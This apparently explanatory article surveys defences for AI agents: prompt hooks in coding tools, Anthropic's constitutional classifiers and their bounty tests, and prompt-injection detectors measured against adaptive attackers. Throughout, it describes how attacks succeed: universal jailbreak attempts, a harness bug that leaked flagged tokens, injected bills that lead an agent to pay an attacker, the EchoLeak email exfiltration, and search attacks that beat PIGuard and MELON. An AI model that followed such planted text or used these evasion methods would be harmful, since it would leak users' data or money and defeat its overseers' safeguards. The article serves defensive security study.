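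Models do not always follow the developer message when a user message conflicts with it. In OpenAI's test of such conflicts, GPT-5 Mini, a small model, scored 0.83 out of 1, and a version with extra training on the instruction hierarchy scored 0.95. These are older, smaller models, and the test is OpenAI's own, but even if a model obeyed a deployment freeze 95% of the time, the deployment system would still need a lock.

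Eternal's message demonstrates how readily a model can follow added text. A sample hook adds an instruction to include the phrase "observatory lanterns lit" near the end of the reply. The user types only a casual greeting, and the model answers it and includes the phrase. In the demonstration, Codex displays the added text in the terminal, so the user can see where the phrase came from, whereas Claude Code keeps added text out of the chat. Anthropic advises developers to write added text as facts, but OpenAI's examples include plain commands, such as "Ask for a clearer reproduction before editing files."

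The same rank is dangerous when the hook copies in outside text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers never to put untrusted text in developer messages, because doing so "gives attackers the highest degree of control". It advises passing such text through user messages instead. A Codex prompt hook can't do this, because everything it adds becomes developer context. If it fetches the title of an open issue, the title outranks the user's request, as it can in Claude Code.

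Better training on the hierarchy could make this worse, because a model that more reliably puts developers above users will also more reliably follow the stranger's title. OpenAI also advises developers to extract only specific fields from outside material, such as a status chosen from a fixed list, which a hook can do.

### Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot

Other coding agents have similar hooks. *AI Hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a product from the security company GitGuardian that uses hooks to block secrets in all three agents. The product needs only the hooks' ability to block. Google's Gemini CLI has a hook called BeforeAgent that can block a prompt or add text to it. GitHub's kit for building on Copilot passes each prompt to a hook, and GitHub's documentation describes using that hook to change or extend the prompt. A Copilot hook can therefore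 remove a password from a pasted error log and send the rest, which Claude Code's prompt hook cannot do.

Rewriting a prompt can break it. Pydantic AI can also edit prompts, and Pydantic warns that its email filter matches the "git@github.com" in an ordinary command for copying a project. The filter replaces the address, so the agent receives a command that no longer works.

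## Anthropic's classifiers for harmful requests

A hook or guardrail is a place to run a check, so its value depends on how good the check is. The strongest published case for screening harmful content comes from Anthropic, which uses classifiers to check conversations with its Claude models for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers are models that sort text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. They mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Anthropic runs the classifiers on its side, together with the model, because a user could remove a check that ran on their own computer.

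### From a written list to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these screens. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids help with acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The list needs permitted uses because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

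The developers then turn the list into training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software produces variants of each example, for instance by translating or paraphrasing it. The wording changes but the label stays the same.
3. A language model writes new jailbreak attempts, which become further harmful examples.
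4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text.

They train two classifiers on the result. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

p(harmful | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops at that token. Users can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for a check on the finished answer. The drawback is that the system can't retract text it has already shown.

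When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

### The 2025 study

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by paying people to attack it, a practice called red teaming. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and estimate that 183 actively participated. Each tester received ten forbidden questions and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a domain. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need many detailed answers to build a weapon, and could not tell which were wrong.

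The testers had some advantages over real attackers. They received a description of the system's design, and after a first submission they usually learned which of their answers had met the standard for payment. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. No report matched an unguarded model's full detail on more than five questions.

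One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens before the answer stopped. OpenAI's parallel guardrails have a similar weakness, since a correct flag helps little if the harness acts on it too late.

The result is impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The grading also gave some credit to long answers full of loosely related technical detail, which probably made the attacks look more successful than they were. On the other hand, testers got paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

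In a smaller comparison within the study, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 14% of the time on a random sample of the testers' prompts. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Input screening accounted for most of the reduction, at least on these prompts.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper system that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

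These results come from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by humans but refused 44% of traffic. The other system, which needed less compute, had a low refusal rate but faced only attacks written in advance, so nobody had studied its responses and tried again.

### Why small error rates matter

The false positive rate matters so much because harmful prompts are rare. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

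- It catches 95 of the 100 harmful prompts.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 999.

The classifier therefore flags 1,094 requests, of which only 95, or just under 9%, are harmful. A person who gets a refusal from this service is very probably innocent, even though the classifier classifies about 99% of requests correctly.

The table shows what happens if the developers improve one of the two rates.

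| Classifier | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

Cutting the false positive rate makes most alarms correct, while catching every harmful prompt barely changes the share that are correct. If harmful prompts were ten times rarer, fewer than one in a hundred of the first classifier's alarms would be correct.

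However, a flag can send the prompt to a slower, more accurate check instead of triggering a refusal. A thousand false alarms would then only use some extra computing time, rather than annoy a lot of users.

### Checking the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this idea in Anthropic's next design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first attacked the old design and found that it missed harm that was apparent only from the question and answer together, because the input classifier received only the question and the output classifier received only the answer.

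Attacks that evaded the old classifiers tended to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Given the gap between those two scores, they worried that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

Anthropic's remedy was to replace the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. This needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when given the answer too. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check the output.

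To reduce compute, Anthropic used a cascade, with a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier checked every conversation and passed on anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic. Only the larger one could cause a refusal. Because the small classifier had to process every conversation, it accounted for about 77% of the compute still used.

The final design replaced the small classifier with a probe. A language model produces lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

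Anthropic had to solve two problems to make the probe work on unfinished answers. First, a single odd word can produce a high score, so Anthropic averaged the score over 16 tokens during training. Second, the training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. To let the probe rate an innocent opening as harmless without a penalty, Anthropic gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's score was highest.

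When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the guarded model's activations, while the classifier is a separate model that uses the text.

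Cunningham and colleagues compared all four systems. Human testers tried to get each one to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table gives the computation each system uses as a percentage of what the old system uses.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
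|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is the clearest result. The 2025 version added about 24% to the cost of running the model. If the old system still added that much, the final one would add less than 1%.

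The improvement in security is probably real but harder to measure, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 queries, but they found one. That difference could partly be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 study's 0.38%. A fairer comparison is with the newer version of the old design in the table, which refused 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, but slightly higher than the rates of the two designs before it.

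Testers in the final round found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. The cascade of two classifiers had passed the same test, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore mainly evidence that they are hard to find.

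Most developers who write their own hooks can't fully copy the final design, because a probe needs the model's activations, which a hook on the user's computer does not receive. They could still build a cascade that runs a quick word search or a small model before a larger model.

### Classifiers in use in 2026

Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. False alarms are therefore less disruptive, because the user usually still gets an answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% from January, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects, including hacking.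 But it suggests that Anthropic accepted far more false alarms than one might expect from the January study.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may then get answers only to requests within that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

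Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic's own tests indicated that weaker models could do the same things, so it considered the bypass minor. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also acknowledged that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

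At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. This let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise screen. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. This is good evidence that the method is as adaptable as Sharma and colleagues had hoped. The revised classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can be used to develop drugs or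 make weapons. Better wording in the constitution can't resolve those cases, since the text of a request may not reveal who is asking or why. Anthropic plans to handle them by giving approved researchers separate access.

By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Ortutay (2026) covers in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. CyberScoop's article conflates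 the release pause with the training delay, but the release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length.

An error rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable successor, because each failure could do more damage. The pause therefore does not mean that the classifiers had got worse. The company's decision that its own screens were not good enough is more persuasive than most outside criticism would be, because it had a strong commercial reason to release its models.

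### Why this success does not carry over to prompt injection

Anthropic's classifiers screen for forbidden subjects. Instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whoever requests them, so a constitution can list them. Prompt injection, however, often involves no forbidden subject.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message tells the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. The user might ask for the same thing on another day, so the request is an attack only because it came from the email. A classifier for weapons would rightly not flag it. The classifier could catch a planted instruction that asked for help with a weapon, but an attacker who wants a customer list doesn't need to mention weapons.

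The training method has the same problem. It labels each example by its content, and the label stays the same when the example is translated or paraphrased. But with prompt injection, the same sentence may need the label "harmless" when the user types it and "attack" when it appears in a web page.

The amount of harm from a single failure also differs. Building a weapon takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a screen can prevent most of the harm even if it sometimes fails. In their illustration, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process had ten steps that each needed a detailed answer, the attacker's chance of completing it would be about 0.6%. An injected instruction, however, may need to work only once. If a screen caught 95% of injection attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who planted 20 would have a 64% chance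 of getting at least one through.

A jailbreaker also usually works through an account, where repeated attempts may draw attention. Anthropic's other defences include analysing patterns of misuse after the fact. The person who planted the line in the email doesn't need an account with Anthropic, and their attempts would appear under the victims' accounts.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only in a chatbot with a fixed set of questions, and they leave open how well the classifiers would work elsewhere. Some of the engineering could still be useful for agents. A cascade makes it practical to check every tool result, and a classifier that receives the user's request along with the agent's actions might detect an action the user never asked for. But it would have to be trained on examples that record where each instruction came from, and attackers would adapt to it.

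## Prompt-injection detectors tested against attackers who adapt

Several companies and research groups have built classifiers to detect prompt injection. These detectors mostly screen tool results, where indirect injections usually arrive. Any tool result may contain text from an outsider, so a detector does not have to identify who wrote the text, only whether it contains an instruction meant for the agent. This is still hard because the agent should follow some of the instructions it finds, such as those in a project's setup guide when a user has asked it to set up the project.

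### How a detector works, and why fixed tests flatter it

A typical detector is a small BERT model, an older type of language model that scores text instead of writing it. Developers train it on known injections and jailbreaks, mixed with harmless text. The harness then either withholds any new text that scores above a set threshold or deletes the offending sentences and passes on the rest.

Three well-known detectors are Meta's PromptGuard, one from the security company Protect AI, and PIGuard from academic researchers. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed all three at just over a hundredth of a second per text, fast enough to check every tool result.

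Most published tests of detectors use static attacks, which the testers fix in advance. The AgentDojo benchmark, for example, gives an agent simulated accounts for banking, travel and office work, and plants instructions in the data it reads. Its standard attack is a single template with different goals inserted. A detector trained on known injections can do well just by recognising wording of that kind. When Ma and colleagues ran 389 of these attacks, the detector PIGuard blocked every one that might have succeeded, on all five models they tried.

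Detectors can score very differently on another fixed test. PIGuard missed an average of 70% of attacks across eight sets that Zou and colleagues assembled, and Protect AI's detector missed 76%. PromptGuard missed only 9% but flagged 40% of harmless texts. Zou and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, so they had some reason to choose tests that the others would fail. Even so, a detector that scores perfectly on one test and misses most attacks on another has probably learned the style of particular attacks.

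### Attackers with plenty of time and information

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

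The attacks came from four families:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would help.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- **Human attackers** use their own judgement. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

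Nasr and colleagues chose the attack families they thought most likely to beat each defence. They tested the four detectors with search and with human attackers. The table gives the search results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column covers only cases where the attack eventually worked.

| Detector | Harmless tasks the agent completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts before first success |
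|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard barely affected the agent's ordinary work but did little to stop the attacks. PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed about half as many harmless tasks with it as without it. None of the four detectors gave good protection without substantially disrupting the agent's ordinary work.

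The detectors did slow the attacker down. With PIGuard, a successful attack typically took 46 attempts instead of 13. The extra attempts cost the attacker money and give a defender more chances to notice the attack, if someone is monitoring the alarms.

Many of the successful texts did not look harmful or appear to override the user, and out of context they could pass for routine office notes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not catch such texts without flagging many more harmless ones. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

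As a group, human attackers did even better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. This exaggerates the gap because it compares one run of the search with the best result from a crowd. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

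These attackers had several advantages that an ordinary criminal might lack:

- After each attempt, the search program received the detector's score and its verdict.
- It could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario.
- It could tailor a text to one known request from the user, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess what the user will ask.
- The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

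Security researchers commonly assume a powerful attacker, because a defence that only works while its design stays secret can fail suddenly. The assumption is also fairly realistic, since anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector and practise against a private copy, where nobody will notice failed attacks.

Attackers can do considerably better when they know how a defence works. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls as before. Search-based attacks got past MELON 76% of the time on one model without information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

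Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. They object to relying on a detector as the main protection.

### An attacker who learns only whether the attack worked

*AutoDojo* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes a far more limited attacker, who can plant text where an agent will read it and count successes, such as payments arriving in an account. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running, what the user has asked or why an attempt failed. A language model revises the planted text over only six rounds.

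The tests covered ten defences and five models, on six suites of tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark called AgentDyn. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, on the AgentDojo tasks. DataFilter is a language model that tries to remove injected instructions from tool results. Progent restricts which tools the agent may use, and CaMeL controls where the information in each tool call may come from. Neither looks for injections.

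| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better.

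PIGuard's rise from 0% to 28% is the clearest example of a static test making a detector look safer than it is. Two of PIGuard's creators also worked on *AutoDojo*, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the result.

PIGuard also cut the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 38 to 25 out of 57, because it removed information the agent needed. On AgentDyn, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7% of tasks without a defence and 5% with PIGuard. With Protect AI's detector, the same agent completed one task in 60.

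Restricting the agent's actions also reduced the number of tasks it completed. CaMeL blocked every attack in this table, but the agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks. Agents using Progent completed fewer than 7% of the AgentDyn tasks, although Progent seems to be the best compromise in this table.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of detector. With no defence, 1.8% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 28% against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard. Adding PIGuard to Haiku cut successful attacks from about seven to three out of 389, but also cut completed harmless tasks from 40 to 27 out of 57. A team that could choose its model would do better to switch to Haiku than to add PIGuard to GPT-4o-mini.

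PIGuard held up much better here than against Nasr and colleagues, who beat it 71% of the time. Access to the detector's scores may not explain the difference. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker similar access, providing PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28% to 23.4% because it had started writing texts that passed the detector but no longer persuaded the agent.

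The number of attempts and the ability to tailor the text to one request probably explain more of the gap. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 attempts at one known request, while Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds and wanted one text that would work on many requests. When the attacker in Ma and colleagues' test could learn which requests it had succeeded on, its success rate on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. The two teams also used different models and tasks, so their figures for PIGuard are not directly comparable.

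### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the users' requests by how much each one left for outside text to decide:

- **Fully specified:** The user names the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one written out in full.
- **Parameters open:** The user names the action, but the details are elsewhere. A request to pay the bill in a certain file is an example, because the amount and the account number are in the file.
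- **Action open:** The user leaves the action itself to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

Attacks usually succeeded more often when the user left more of the task open. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified cases, 31.1% of cases with open parameters and 54.2% of cases with an open action. With Protect AI's detector, the figures were 3.9%, 18.5% and 45.8%.

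The action-open figures are rough because they come from only 24 attack cases based on four user requests. The same pattern appeared in two of the three AgentDyn suites, but not in the third, which covers everyday errands.

There is good reason to expect the pattern, though. An instruction to send money is out of place when the user has asked the agent to change an address, but if the user has asked it to do everything on a list, a planted item looks like any other. In one of the bill-paying tests, the altered bill contained no sentence that read as a command. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

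A classifier that examines only the bill can't tell whether the account number is correct. The agent should instead check the number against something the attacker can't edit, such as a saved list of payees, or ask the user before paying. Users can also reduce the risk by writing more specific requests, but much of an agent's appeal is that it can work from less specific ones.

A comparable failure had already been found in a deployed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed the flaw, called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing malicious instructions, which Copilot might later retrieve while answering an ordinary question. Copilot could then leak internal information to the sender without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft's classifier for detecting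 prompt injections failed to catch the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it knew of no affected customers.

### Defences that reported resistance

Some defences have done well in adaptive tests run by their own developers. Like Anthropic's probe for harmful requests, the detector PIShield uses a model's activations. Zou and colleagues found that activations differ between texts with and without an instruction, and trained a simple linear classifier on 20,000 examples to detect the difference. In their static tests, PIShield missed 1.4% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts.

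Zou and colleagues then tested their detector, PIShield, against an attacker with full access to both the model and the detector. The attacker used a gradient-based method to make each injection harder to detect while keeping it effective. PIShield still missed at most 2% of the attacks on each of four datasets. Zou and colleagues suggest that evading detection conflicts with staying effective, because text that is better at making the model follow it also looks more like an instruction.

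The attacker in this test had complete information but used a weak method. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three families of attack. Zou and colleagues ran their gradient-based attack for 100 rounds and did not try search or human attackers. The test also did not include agents using tools, as its four datasets contain questions and short texts.

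PIShield may also suit agents less well because it looks for instructions, and the altered bill contained none that a reader would notice. A setup guide contains many legitimate instructions, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag harmless ones. This test doesn't show that PIShield would withstand the attacks that defeated the older detectors, though it may turn out to be better than they were.

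*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks the action the agent proposes instead of the text it has read, so it is not really a detector. Before the agent starts, a language model uses the user's request to list the tool calls it expects and where their details should come from. Ordinary code approves any action that matches the list. A second model assesses any other action, and SIEVE then approves it, blocks it or asks the user.

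On AgentLure, a benchmark of 320 attacks, SIEVE cut the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.9%, while the agent still completed 97.5% of its harmless tasks. For the adaptive test, Liang and colleagues gave a language model SIEVE's scoring rules and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original attack. The model then rewrote the planted text, and the success rate rose to 7.5%.

This attacker also knew a lot but got only one rewrite, so it couldn't learn from its failures. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker almost no information but let it try repeatedly. Both teams call their attacks adaptive, so readers can learn little from that word alone about how hard a test was.

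SIEVE's failures fit the pattern in *AutoDojo*. Liang and colleagues examined all 19 attacks that succeeded before the rewriting. In each, the user had told the agent to follow an outside source, such as a calendar entry, and the attacker had replaced all of its contents, so SIEVE had no genuine version to compare them with. The researchers conclude that such cases need evidence from outside the conversation, such as an authenticated copy of the original.

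### What the model developers report

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Their recent figures are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues. The table lists several from 2026, taken from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5, The Decoder for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6 Sol.

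| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, no added safeguards, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
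| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Direct injection by an automated attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, average over several tests | 3.77% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but most attacks on its use of a computer screen eventually succeeded. A team that adds screen control to a coding agent therefore can't rely on the coding result.

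Those results also compare success rates with and without Anthropic's safeguards. After 200 attempts, the safeguards had reduced the success rate by about a quarter, which is worthwhile, but the attacker still succeeded more often than not. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two success rates would fit a test with only 14 scenarios, in which the attacker succeeded in three fewer with the safeguards on.

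Indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. A check on the user's prompt would therefore mostly guard against direct attacks, which this model already resists best. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are for attempts in its own tests, not the probability of a breach in real use.

Google's published figures are from 2025 and cover models it has since replaced. In an email scenario, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks. It also uses protections outside the model, including injection classifiers and requests for the user's confirmation.

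In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had reached much the same view of static tests as Nasr and colleagues. SecurityBrief reports that they found simple defences worked well against attacks that did not adapt but less well against attacks that did. Google explains in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it tests with the strongest attacks it can build because little can be learned from weak ones.

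Several differences probably account for most of the gap between the 90% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues reported and the low single-digit rates in recent system cards. The models in the system cards are newer, and their developers have trained them to resist injection. *AutoDojo* suggests that this matters a great deal, since the same attack method succeeded 52.4% of the time against one undefended model and 1.8% against another. The number of attempts also differs, from 15 in the Gray Swan test to as many as 800 in the search by Nasr and colleagues. Some tests report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. The second measure gives a much higher figure for the same model.

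Whether a test finds zero successful attacks also depends on the attacker. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, every static attack failed against GPT-5 Mini without any detector, but their search program then succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Opus 5's result of zero in web browsing is encouraging and may hold up better, but it covers 129 scenarios chosen by the model's developer.

Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the figures in the table are current only as of mid-2026.

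### How small chances add up

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

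| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a defence becomes ten times better, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. The extra attempts are a serious obstacle if each one requires a new account or a phone call, but a minor one if the attacker can post the same text on a thousand web pages, or on one page that a thousand agents will read.

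Real attempts are not fully independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that attacks on Opus 4.6 would succeed about 95% of the time within 15 attempts. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard. Repeating a hopeless attack does not help much, so the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may improve on the first attempt.

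The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and an agent reads 100 of them during a task, the agent has about a 63% chance of losing at least one. This may help explain why PIGuard did so much damage in *AutoDojo* even though it flagged only 0.7% of harmless texts in the tests by Zou and colleagues. The *AutoDojo* harness scored every sentence separately and deleted those PIGuard flagged, and losing one sentence can ruin a task if it contains an account number the agent needs.

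Sending flagged text to a closer check, as Anthropic's cascade does, would reduce this damage. Developers can also limit the number of attempts, for example by having the harness stop reading from a source after its first confirmed injection. This limit works against an attacker who keeps trying the same agent, but it does little when one planted text reaches a thousand users, because each user's harness records only one attempt.

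## Whether added repository files and timestamps help

No detector catches every injection, so any text a harness adds to the context carries some risk. The harness should add text only if it helps the agent enough to justify that risk.

A language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so it doesn't include today's date, the programmer's current branch, uncommitted changes or how a particular project runs its tests. An agent with tools can look up most of this. The computer's clock gives the date, the version-control program Git lists the branch and the uncommitted changes, and the project's documentation often gives the test command. Adding such facts in advance therefore mostly saves the agent a few steps. An instruction file helps more when it may be the only record of a fact, such as a team's decision to abandon a library that its code still uses everywhere.

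### Instruction files and success rates

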